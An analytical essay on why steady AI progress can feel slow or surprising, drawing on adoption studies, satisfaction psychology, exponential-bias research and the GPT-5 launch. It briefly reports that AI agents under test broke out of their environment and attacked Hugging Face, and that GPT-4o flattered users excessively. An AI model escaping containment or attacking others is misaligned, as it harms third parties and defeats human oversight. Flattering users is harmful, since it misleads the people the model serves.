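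METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three models from the second half of 2026 that the company hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that METR also identified a much older one, which it calls Unreleased 2022, so Anthropic was keeping models internal before the first public version of Claude. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

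A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't distort the apparent pace of progress, but changing the delay does. Suppose internal models improve by 14 points a year. If companies always release them after three months, the public models are 3.5 points behind but improve just as fast. If the delay grows from three months to six over the course of a year, the public sees only nine months of progress that year, or 10.5 points. If it shrinks back to three months over the next year, the public sees 15 months of progress, or 17.5 points, even though the internal models improved at the same rate in both years.

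AI companies can also get more out of a model than their customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a loose estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that these companies run their AI with about 10,000 times more computation than the public can. So even after a model is released, customers don't have access to the same capability as the company.

A company can easily exaggerate how capable an unreleased model is, since nobody outside can try it. Such models deserve weight as evidence when an outside evaluator has seen their scores, as METR did at Anthropic, but a company's hints about an impressive internal model deserve very little.

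### From writing code to shipping software

People may also take a long time to start using a released feature, and longer still to benefit from it. Software is a good example because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, launched the first widely used AI coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2022. By the end of 2024, about a third of new software functions in the United States were written with AI support, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which bases the estimate on more than 30 million Python contributions. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones, so usage was a poor guide to who benefited.

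That figure predates the spread of coding agents, which can carry out a whole task. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026, using public activity and Microsoft's internal records of who had started using which AI tool. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; "sync" agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and "async" agents, which work on a task alone.

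Developers who adopt AI tools may have been about to write more code anyway. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Using the previous year also avoided comparing AI users with people who were using other AI tools without the researchers knowing. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the same method found no comparable effect for coding tools without AI. These checks strengthen the result, but it's still less certain than one from a randomised trial.

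| What the researchers counted | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI made developers seventeen times as productive or 30% more productive, depending on the row of the table. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers now report finishing work in minutes that used to take a whole day. Those reports and the 30% figure can both be accurate, because someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide that it's ready.

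Demirer and colleagues summarise this bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which is very low. With the two inputs weighted equally, an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the formula for the combined output Y is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

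A is what AI helps to produce, H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling A raises Y by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%, so the first doubling provides about four-fifths of the possible gain. Y can rise by more than 26% only if people work faster at the later stages or AI takes over those stages.

Cotra's calculation of AI's effect on research corresponds to an elasticity of 1, which sets no such ceiling. The 0.25 from ordinary software projects can't simply replace her figure, because AI research is limited mainly by computation for experiments.

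The effect on releases has grown with each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and all three kinds of tools together raised them by 30%. Based on the formula, the likely reason is that autocomplete helped only with writing code, whereas agents can also prepare changes for review, which relieves some of the later bottlenecks.

More releases haven't led to more use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and a little on Google Play, but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased on any of the four, and a growing share of these apps failed to find even a modest audience.

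The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. The data can't separate these explanations, because they measure use only through downloads and ratings. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. For now, a surge of new apps is evidence that apps have become easier to make.

### How quickly will people feel it?

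Lambert thinks AI's effects will take decades to reach most people because it has given them few tangible new goods. During a few weeks off for his wedding, he used AI only for searches and creative work such as the seating chart. He contrasts AI with the first two industrial revolutions, which brought people cheaper clothes, cookware, sewing machines, indoor plumbing and better light. AI's benefits may be larger in the end but harder to notice, since a patient whose family doctor prescribes a miracle cure may never connect it with OpenAI or Anthropic.

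Lambert expects AI to become as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the American economy. But he guesses that the average American's home, appliances and relationships will look much the same in 50 years.

The comparison with the industrial revolutions is a little unfair because Lambert's lists of goods cover many decades, while the current AI boom is less than five years old. He also cites Engels' pause, the period from 1790 to 1840 when British working-class wages stagnated while output per person grew rapidly. That example supports his prediction that AI will spread slowly. It also shows that an industrial revolution could go on for half a century without raising many workers' wages, so a lack of visible benefits after five years is weak evidence of how important AI will become.

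Mollick pays more attention to organisations, and he thinks they are falling behind. Companies that made their AI plans before the winter of 2025 assumed a system could do about two hours of work and would make frequent mistakes. Within months, a single prompt could produce at least sixteen hours' worth. Institutions move at the speed of people and committees, so he thinks the gap will keep widening as long as AI keeps improving exponentially.

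Mollick's best example of fast adoption is OpenAI. A quarter of its workers run at least four agents at once every week, and its legal and human resources staff have adopted agents at nearly the same rate as its technical staff. Mollick suggests that other workplaces may follow. However, OpenAI's employees are probably far from typical AI users. They have generous access to the best models, and their employer's business depends on showing that the tools work.

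For other firms, price is a smaller obstacle than finding a problem worth solving and somebody who can tell whether the AI's software is right. Mollick cites an experiment in which Epoch had Claude Opus 4.7 work alone for 14 hours on a software package that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The run cost $251. Mollick reports that knowing the subject well mattered more than being a programmer for getting useful work out of Claude Code.

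Lambert and Mollick both expect models to improve much faster than people change what they do. But Lambert expects AI to spread gradually over about 50 years, while Mollick expects sudden changes, such as when a model becomes good enough to threaten a business or a computer network. So far, the coding study's results on finished products fit Lambert's view better. The evidence would start to favour Mollick's view if agents took over review and testing and the number of useful releases then jumped.

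Slow adoption of AI across the economy wouldn't refute the claim that AI is speeding up its own development. That feedback loop only requires a few thousand people at AI companies to use the tools, and they already do. A slower loop, in which revenue pays for more chips, does depend on customers finding enough uses for new models.

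## How expectations decide what seems magical or normal

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Sam Altman predicted that people would get used to superintelligence a little at a time. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote, meaning the minimum a product needs to compete. He expected people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph to soon wonder when it would write a beautiful novel, and people who were amazed by a small working program to wonder when it would create a whole company.

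If he is right, whether AI seems to be advancing quickly or to have stalled depends partly on what people expected. Users may be disappointed with a model even when it has improved on schedule, and a fairly ordinary model can astonish someone who has never tried AI.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligence once machines have it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In her 2004 book *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described how people no longer accept a solution as evidence of intelligence once researchers have found it, so AI seems to consist only of the problems that remain.

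Chess is the standard example of people discounting an AI achievement once it happens. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had relied on brute force and understood nothing. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also central problems in AI until computers could do them well, and most people now think of them as ordinary software.

Changing one's mind in this way is sometimes reasonable. Deep Blue won by searching an enormous number of positions and could only play chess, which showed that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence. A critic who dropped chess as a test of intelligence after 1997 was therefore responding to real evidence, but it would be a mistake to treat the achievement as if it had never happened.

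It's often hard to tell afterwards whether a critic has learned something or just changed their standard. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune (2026) that escaping and getting out of control would be only part of a singularity, and that the incident didn't prove AI had become an independent intelligence. He may have held that standard all along, but checking would require a definition he wrote down before July.

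The AI effect makes progress look slower than it is by changing which tests people find impressive, but it can't change a score on a fixed test. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That month, Lambert asked what percentage of Americans would care.

### Satisfaction depends on the comparison

Marketing researchers have studied a similar effect in ordinary products since the 1970s. According to expectation-disconfirmation theory, people compare what they get with what they expected, and the difference strongly affects how satisfied they are. *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (Oliver, 1980) supported the theory with a two-stage field study of people who had a flu vaccination and people who didn't.

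In its simplest form, the theory implies that two customers whose purchases met their expectations should be equally satisfied. *Attaining Satisfaction* describes an objection, that the standard people use can change with the situation. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* points out that someone who expected a bad product and got one isn't pleased to have been right. Researchers have therefore proposed other standards, such as what the customer wanted or how earlier products from the same brand performed. An AI user has even more standards to choose from, because she can compare a new model with last month's model, a rival's model, the launch video or the superintelligence she has read about.

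How well the product works also matters directly. A laboratory experiment in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* found that perceived performance affected satisfaction over and above expectations and surprise. One simple way to write all this down is

satisfaction = aE + b(P − E) + cP,

where E is expected performance, P is perceived performance and the weights a, b and c are positive. Suppose a is 1, b is 3 and c is 1 (invented numbers). An improvement of one unit that nobody expected raises satisfaction by b + c, or 4. If everybody expected it, E rises as well and satisfaction goes up by only a + c, or 2. Promising one more unit without delivering it changes satisfaction by a − b, or −2. A company can therefore make its customers less happy by advertising a model that it hasn't changed.

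In 1984, the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues described how people's expectations of product features change. An attractive feature pleases people when it is present, but nobody misses it when it is absent. People hardly notice a must-be feature until it fails. Attractive features tend to become must-be features over time, which is roughly what Altman means by "table stakes". An established AI product can therefore become more reliable with almost nobody noticing, yet draw widespread complaints when it loses a single feature.

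Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, a more general psychological theory from the 1940s, holds that people judge an event by how far it is from the average of the events they have known. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness and described a treadmill on which people react briefly to good or bad news and then return to neutral. Allen Parducci showed in 1968 that satisfaction also depends on how events are spread around the average. So the same total progress could leave a different impression if it came in a few big releases rather than many small ones.

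### An illustration of surprise

A small model shows how steady progress can come to feel like nothing much. It is an illustration, and no study has fitted its numbers to AI users. Let P be the ability of the best model, which rises by g points each month, and let E be what a user expects. Her surprise is s = P − E. Each month she raises her expectations by a fixed share α of the surprise, so the next month's surprise is

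(1 − α)s + g.

Surprise stops changing when this equals s, at s = g/α. If ability rises by 1 point a month, close to the recent pace on Epoch's index, and she closes a fifth of the gap each month, her surprise settles at 1/0.2, or 5 points. Her expectations then stay about five months behind the models, and each month surprises her as much as the last, however far the models advance.

| What happens | Surprise at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
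|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at 1 point a month | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The pace doubles to 2 | 5 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| The pace falls from 2 back to 1 | 10 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| One model adds 10 extra points, then the pace stays at 1 | 15 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

An observer feels a change of pace for some months, and then the new pace feels normal too. Her surprise is a bad guide to how fast AI is improving at any moment. She is about as surprised three months after the pace doubles as three months after it halves. She is still more surprised than usual six months after one unusual model, even though the pace never changed.

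Bigger, rarer releases make her surprise swing more widely. If companies released a year's 12 points all at once, her surprise would jump to about 12.9 on release day and fall to 1.1 just before the next release, but its average over the year would still be 5. Even if capabilities improved steadily, she would be amazed at each release and then less impressed every month until the next one.

So far, the user has only reacted to what she has already seen. Suppose she also expects ability to rise by h points every month. Surprise then settles at (g − h)/α. If h equals g, her surprise falls to zero however large g is, so a lack of surprise is compatible with very fast progress. Altman predicts roughly this case when he writes that expectations and capabilities will rise equally quickly. Mollick similarly writes in One Useful Thing that people who understand the trends will find the present much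 less surprising.

If she expects faster gains than actually occur, her surprise turns negative. With real gains of 1 point a month and expected gains of 1.5, her surprise settles at −2.5, and she is permanently disappointed even though the technology keeps improving at the same rate.

This result depends on her thinking in points. Suppose she instead thinks in hours of work, and the length of task a model can do doubles every four months. With the same α of a fifth, her expectations stay at about half the real figure, or nearly four months behind. But the gap in hours also doubles every four months, so she should be more amazed each year even though the growth rate is constant. Whether steady progress feels flat or breathtaking could therefore depend on the scale people use, which may explain why engineers who give models longer and longer projects sound more excited than people who ask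 them better and better questions.

Some people who seem to have adapted may just not be using the new abilities. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi disputes Altman's claim that most people are used to today's AI. He thinks they mostly ignore it, because they are busy, take a few easy benefits and don't notice how much is left. He adds that he hadn't found time to work out everything OpenAI's o3 could do. In the model, someone like this isn't closing the gap. Her P has barely moved, because she measures it by the two or three things she asks for.

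### Guessing where a curve is going

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a made-up pollution index and asked them to predict its future values. One series, printed in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, runs 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

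Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, found that when a series multiplied by e^b at each step, people continued it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). Here α (unrelated to the α above) was 1 or slightly more, and β was typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone would predict about 400 for 1980, less than a fiftieth of the right answer. Showing people more data points did not improve their predictions.

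The same error applied to AI would lead to a very large underestimate. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows from one hour to 64 hours in two years, but a person with a β of 0.2 would expect it to reach only about 2 hours 20 minutes.

People misperceive exponential growth considerably less when it is shown as a falling series, according to the abstract of a 1977 study by the same research group. About a quarter of the people who saw the falling series as numbers gave statistically correct answers. AI progress could be presented the same way, as the number of pieces a manager must cut a 128-hour project into before a model can do each piece. If models can do one-hour tasks now and that length doubles every four months, the number of pieces falls from 128 to 64, 32, 16 and then 8, and most readers can probably see that it will soon reach 1.

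According to Schonger and Sele (2021), researchers have since found the same bias beyond pollution indices, in estimates of plant growth, economic growth and financial returns. But the people in the original experiments had only a list of numbers and their intuition. An analyst with METR's chart can calculate the doubling, and must instead judge whether the trend will continue. The bias is a good reason to distrust a gut feeling that AI can't possibly do week-long projects soon, but it isn't evidence that AI will do them.

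Altman writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If ability doubles every four months, it was an eighth of today's level a year ago and will be eight times today's level a year from now. The past year's gain is therefore seven-eighths of today's level, and the next year's gain will be seven times today's level. This pattern holds at every point on the curve, so the feeling that a steep rise is about to begin is not evidence of whether the percentage growth rate is increasing.

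### Who finds AI magical

People who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and, for many purposes, more willing to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found this in seven studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In their online poll, 64% of 301 people predicted instead that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

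In one of the studies, 1,006 Americans, chosen to match the population, took a 25-question test about AI. They then rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" from 1 to 7, and said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five tasks, including inventing a recipe and coming up with a funny story. Each additional correct answer was associated with a magic rating 0.09 points lower and a preference for AI 0.10 points lower. A difference of ten correct answers therefore corresponds to a difference of about one point on both scales.

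The next study, with 1,000 people and a 17-question test, matters more for judging progress because it also measured how capable people thought AI was. The people who knew less saw AI as more magical, felt more awe and were more afraid of its effect on humanity, but they rated it as less capable at things like composing a song or driving a car. These lower ratings don't fit the warning in the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) that selling AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate it, though that may be true of particular advertisements.

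The type of task also matters. In the last study, some of the 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. Among them, people who knew less about AI tended to want it more. The relationship reversed among participants who considered related tasks that don't seem to need those qualities, such as checking the outlet's facts. This fits Tully and colleagues' proposed explanation that a task seems magical when people think only a human could do it and can't see how a machine does it.

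These studies compare different people at one time. They measured participants' knowledge of AI but did not change it, so they can't show that learning how a model works makes it seem less magical. People who are hard to impress may also be the ones who read about AI. The studies also did not follow participants as later models came out. They do support the narrower conclusion that whether someone calls a new product magical depends partly on what that person knows, and that the reaction is weak evidence of how much the product can do.

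### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

The best measurement of how fast people get used to a changing world comes from research on weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and the usual differences between places and seasons.

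People wrote more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year. But in the colder parts of the data, a week 3°C below the old average stopped attracting extra comment once such weeks had occurred in a county for more than five years in a row. Hot and humid weeks became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less certain. The pattern suggests that people base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years ago, especially the most recent two to four years of that period.

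The researchers also scored the mood of posts that did not mention weather. They found that extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years, even though people had stopped remarking on the weather.

Moore and colleagues then calculated what this would mean for the rest of the century if emissions stay high. They define normal as a weighted average of past temperatures. If temperatures rise by a steady amount each year and the weather behind people's idea of normal is four years old on average, each year seems hotter than normal by only four years' worth of warming. With natural variation included, 26% of their simulated years were cooler than people expected, even though the century's warming was large and continuous. The surprise illustration uses a similar calculation, with 1/α in place of the four years.

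The comparison with AI has limits. People can choose whether to try a new model, unlike the weather, and marketing can raise their expectations before they do. Weather also varies so much from week to week that it hides a slow trend, which has no exact equivalent in AI. Five years is also longer than ChatGPT took to go from a curiosity to a tool for hundreds of millions of people. The researchers suggest that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. A dramatic event such as the attack on Hugging Face could stay memorable in the same way.

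The difference between noticing something and being affected by it probably does carry over to AI. If people stop talking about AI's abilities, there will be fewer excited posts, but the abilities may be just as useful or dangerous as before.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its name alone had raised expectations for more than two years. Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Many users were disappointed, and some commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. People who had grown attached to an older model, GPT-4o, protested when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Within about a day, OpenAI said it would bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

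On the tests, GPT-5 was a very large advance over GPT-4, about 24 points on Epoch's index. Several things kept people from feeling this.

Heavy users had already received most of the gain from the releases in between, and GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points above o3. But o3 was less than four months old, and at the usual pace of reasoning models, the expected gain over that time was only a little over 4 points. The shortfall is smaller than the usual error in a single score. Daily o3 users were right that GPT-5 was a small step, but its size was consistent with a steady trend because so little time had passed.

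That can't explain the reaction of most users, who had rarely used a reasoning model. Altman said a few days after the launch that fewer than 1% of free users and only 7% of Plus subscribers had been using one on a given day. For everyone else, GPT-5 should have been a big improvement over GPT-4o. But on the first day, the system that routed questions to either the fast model or the reasoning model stopped working for several hours, so many people formed their first impression of GPT-5 from the weaker, fast model.

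Many of the answers they got also had no room for improvement. Suppose GPT-4o handled 95% of a person's requests and GPT-5 handled 98%. Failures would drop by more than half, but someone who sends ten requests a week would go from one failure every two weeks to one every five. To tell those rates apart reliably, that person would need to send nearly 600 requests to each model, which would take more than a year with each.

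Tone was the most visible difference. GPT-4o was warm and often flattering. OpenAI had withdrawn one version in April 2025 for flattering people too much, and it designed GPT-5 to flatter less. Many users found the new model cold. In Kano's terms, friendliness had become a must-be feature, so users were angry to lose it, and a better score in mathematics could not make up for that. These users had a real complaint, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 friendlier. But the complaint was about the product's manner, so it is hardly evidence about how fast models were improving.

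The commentators who saw a wall went beyond what the launch could show, and the pace on Epoch's index did not drop afterwards.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Written forecasts are a better record of what people expected than their memories, since an outcome tends to seem obvious once it has happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results at gold-medal level. Both groups of forecasters also underestimated progress on several standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

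The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It predicted that the best models would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the real figure was about 75%. A follow-up by the same team in early 2026 found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast speed.

That verdict has become less clear. The same group's newest estimate puts the speed-up from AI's own research work five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another, and events can overtake it later. The two cases also show that experts don't always underestimate AI and enthusiasts don't always exaggerate it. A few related benchmarks aren't enough to tell which mistake is more common.

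Vague forecasts are hard to judge. In his essay, Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. OpenAI's mathematics results make that look right, but the essay doesn't define a novel insight, so a sceptic could have rejected almost any example. His prediction that 2027 may bring robots able to do tasks in the real world is vague in the same way, since warehouse robots already do some real-world tasks.

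### Correcting an impression

The easiest correction is to write down an expectation before a launch, with a number, a range and the date, like the earlier forecast of about 169 on Epoch's index for a record-setting model in early December 2026, with 175 as the upper limit. It also helps to list a few tasks that the new model will probably still fail. If the model then does them all and the reader is unimpressed, the list at least shows that those tasks came to seem normal only after the launch.

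A person can track AI progress by repeating the same tasks, much as the industry uses benchmarks. Mollick has used one prompt for years, an otter on an aeroplane using wifi. Thirty months ago, the best image generator produced a picture from it. This autumn, as he describes in One Useful Thing, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, illustrated and scored a film on the theme, with a few flaws. The comparison is vivid but loose, because this time he asked for "the ultimate" video and the model could use his subscriptions to other companies' tools. To measure only the difference between models, he would have had to keep the request and the tools the same.

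The choice of tasks matters more than their number. Easy tasks barely distinguish the old model from the new one, as the example of 95% and 98% showed. If the old model succeeds on 30% of a set of harder tasks and the new one on 60%, about 40 attempts with each are usually enough to see the difference. A few easy tasks are still worth including to catch things that used to work and have broken. The reader should keep the tasks private, so that they don't end up in training data, and add new ones without removing the old.

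Rerunning an old model is a better way to compare it with new ones than relying on memory. People who recall GPT-4 as nearly as good as today's models are probably remembering how impressed they were. The old and new models should get the same requests on the same day, with the same tools. Companies retire models, so anyone who wants to make this comparison later should save the models' answers now.

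Names and prices influence judgement, and even experienced people misjudge their own results, like the developers who felt faster with AI while working more slowly. To compare two models without knowing which is which, a reader can ask a friend to remove the labels, shuffle the answers and keep a record of which model wrote each one. A reader who prefers the new model in at least 15 of 20 pairs probably has a real preference, because someone with no preference would get a result that lopsided, in either direction, only about 4% of the time. Style can still reveal the model, as GPT-4o's would have, so it helps to count separately which answer in each pair is correct and which is nicer to read.
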